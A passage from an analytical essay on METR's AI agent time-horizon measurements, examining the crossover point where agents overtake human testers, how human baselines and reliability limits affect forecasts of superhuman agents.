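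This crossover point had doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same period. The post argues that even if 80% horizons take years to reach months or years, it doesn't follow that human-level AI is many years off. By its figures, METR's testers would complete only 3% of month-long tasks, so an 80% requirement holds agents to a far higher standard than these people could meet.

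The crossover can double faster than the agent's own horizon without agents' slopes becoming any more like people's. With slopes fixed at 0.76 for agents and 0.55 for people, the formula gives 3.6 doublings of the crossover for every doubling of the horizon, which matches the ratio of the two doubling times, 6.8 to 1.9.

The post also predicts that agents' slopes will catch up, which would make the denominator zero and the crossover infinite. A statistical comparison gave 99% of the weight to a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, although the author warns that this result depends on which models one includes. Shortly afterwards, METR published its results for Claude Opus 4.5. The crossover rose from 440 minutes for the previous data point, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to 444 billion minutes, or about 3.7 million working years.

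The author cautions against taking that figure literally, and it is sensitive to small changes in the slope. Opus 4.5's slope was 0.40 on the post's scale, compared with 0.38 for people. If it were 0.45, with the same 50% horizon, the crossover would be at about ten working months.

A flatter slope also has a drawback, which is a wider reliability gap. Opus 4.5's curve resembled the human one because its 80% horizon was more than ten times shorter than its 50% horizon. The measure can also get worse when performance improves. When METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the fitted curve became steeper. By the formula above, that change cuts the crossover from at least hundreds of millions of minutes to under 100 hours.

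There may be no real trend in the slopes. A commenter pointed out that the ratio between OpenAI models' 50% and 80% horizons had risen and fallen without a clear direction. The author replied that the trend in those models' slopes was statistically significant, but conceded that the trend across all companies became significant only with Opus 4.5. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that one slope shared by all AI models predicts unseen results best. If agents share a fixed slope steeper than people's, the crossover will keep growing quickly but never become infinite.

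The human data are a bigger problem. METR has played down its testers' failure rates because the testers had too little incentive to finish long tasks. Rein said on AXRP that some lacked experience with a particular tool, some got bored, and some may have quit hard tasks early to earn bonuses on easier ones. He considers a success much more informative than a failure, since it proves that someone can do the task in a given time.

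To allow for this, the post also compares agents with hypothetical stronger testers, who do no better on the shortest tasks but whose success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. The last column below shows the same comparison for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a slope of 0.8.

| People's success on 16-hour tasks | Date the post projects for agents to beat people at every length | Length at which people overtake the 40-hour agent |
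|---|---|---|
| 22% (METR's testers) | September 2026 | About 20 working years |
| 50% | December 2026 | About two work weeks |
| 80% | April 2027 | Just under six hours |

Compared with METR's actual testers, the best agents of late 2026 are ahead at every task length anyone has measured. The curves cross at 20 working years, where both would succeed about once in 260 attempts, so the comparison is meaningless there. Compared with people who complete 80% of 16-hour tasks, the same agents fall behind before the end of a working day. With the middle row's testers, even Opus 4.5's crossover drops from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes, slightly less than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.

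Agentic superintelligence means outperforming the best experts, so the lower rows are more relevant. But the objection to a fixed 80% requirement still has some force, because nobody knows how often the best experts would succeed at a year-long task from METR's trend. Lifland and Jurkovic tried to allow for this. They put the required horizon at six months if the best people, with strong incentives, set the task times, and Lifland put it at ten years under METR's existing method. The choice of human baseline therefore changes the required horizon by more than four doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the recent pace.

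### Ability that builds up behind the limit

Suppose that by 2028 agents have every ability they need for superhuman work except reliability, and that nobody finds a fix until 2032. Their other abilities would keep improving during those four years. Superhuman agents would arrive late, but they would be well beyond human level from the start, and companies would have much more computing power to run them.

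Dwarkesh Patel made a similar argument in June 2025. He doubted that agents would soon learn on the job, but he expected a huge jump in their value once they did, partly because copies doing different jobs could pool what they learned.

A sudden fix does not by itself mean that superhuman agents arrive earlier. In the example, the missing fix delays them by four years, and nothing that accumulates in the meantime makes up for the delay. The date is earlier only relative to a forecast that extrapolates slow progress in reliability, which might have given 2036. This argument gives a forecaster who already expects 2028 no reason to move to an earlier date.

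In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that METR's findings at Anthropic persuaded him that AI would fully automate AI research much sooner than he had thought, but only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. Such acceleration requires better AI to add enough research effort to produce still better AI, even with a fixed amount of computing power. He thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still stop this feedback loop. If a reliability limit were keeping AI from using abilities it already had, removing the limit would produce one large jump without the loop, but progress would need the loop to keep accelerating afterward.

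The shortest current forecasts also don't depend on a sudden fix for the reliability limit. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast to 2027 because AI already seemed to be speeding up research, not because the horizon curve had bent upwards.

### Whether there is one thing to fix

The accumulated-ability argument works only if reliability is the last thing missing and has one main cause. GPT-5's repeated runs suggest that inconsistency between runs is a small part of the problem. If GPT-5 always solved the tasks it solved in only some runs, its success rate on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours would rise from about 50% to 67%. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.8, that gain is equivalent to four or five months of progress at the recent pace.

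The tasks that GPT-5 never solved might still share a cause. If it always failed them because it never checked its assumptions, learning to check them could fix many of these failures at once. As a partial precedent, models that reasoned before answering in Sinha and colleagues' tests no longer became less accurate after earlier mistakes. But when reasoning models arrived, METR's time horizons began to double faster rather than jump, which suggests that other kinds of failure soon became the limit.

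Lifland and Jurkovic treated reliability as one of several obstacles. One of their methods adds up the time needed to close a series of gaps. The first is completing month-long coding tasks with 80% reliability, given clear instructions and tests. After that, agents have to handle very large programs, work from a vague description with no tests, manage several connected projects, learn the specialised work of an AI company, and become much faster and cheaper. Lifland's median for the first gap was 18 months, at 2024's pace of progress, and his medians for the later gaps add up to about 25 months. The professional forecasters at FutureSearch gave figures of 13 and 62 months. Agents have closed part of these gaps since April 2025, but even if the first had closed instantly, most of the forecast time would have remained.

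That method assumes that agents close the gaps one after another. If they close them in parallel, their other abilities can improve while the slowest gap still limits them. But the slowest gap may not be a reliability problem that engineers can easily fix. For FutureSearch, the largest remaining gap was working without tests, at 18 months, and Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as it is when choosing a research direction.

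A general fix for unreliability should raise agents' 80% horizons towards their 50% horizons in many kinds of work at about the same time. Up to May 2026, the ratio between METR's two horizons stayed roughly constant. In OpenAI's own research that autumn, agents' success rates still differed widely between kinds of work, so unreliability looks more like several separate problems than one.
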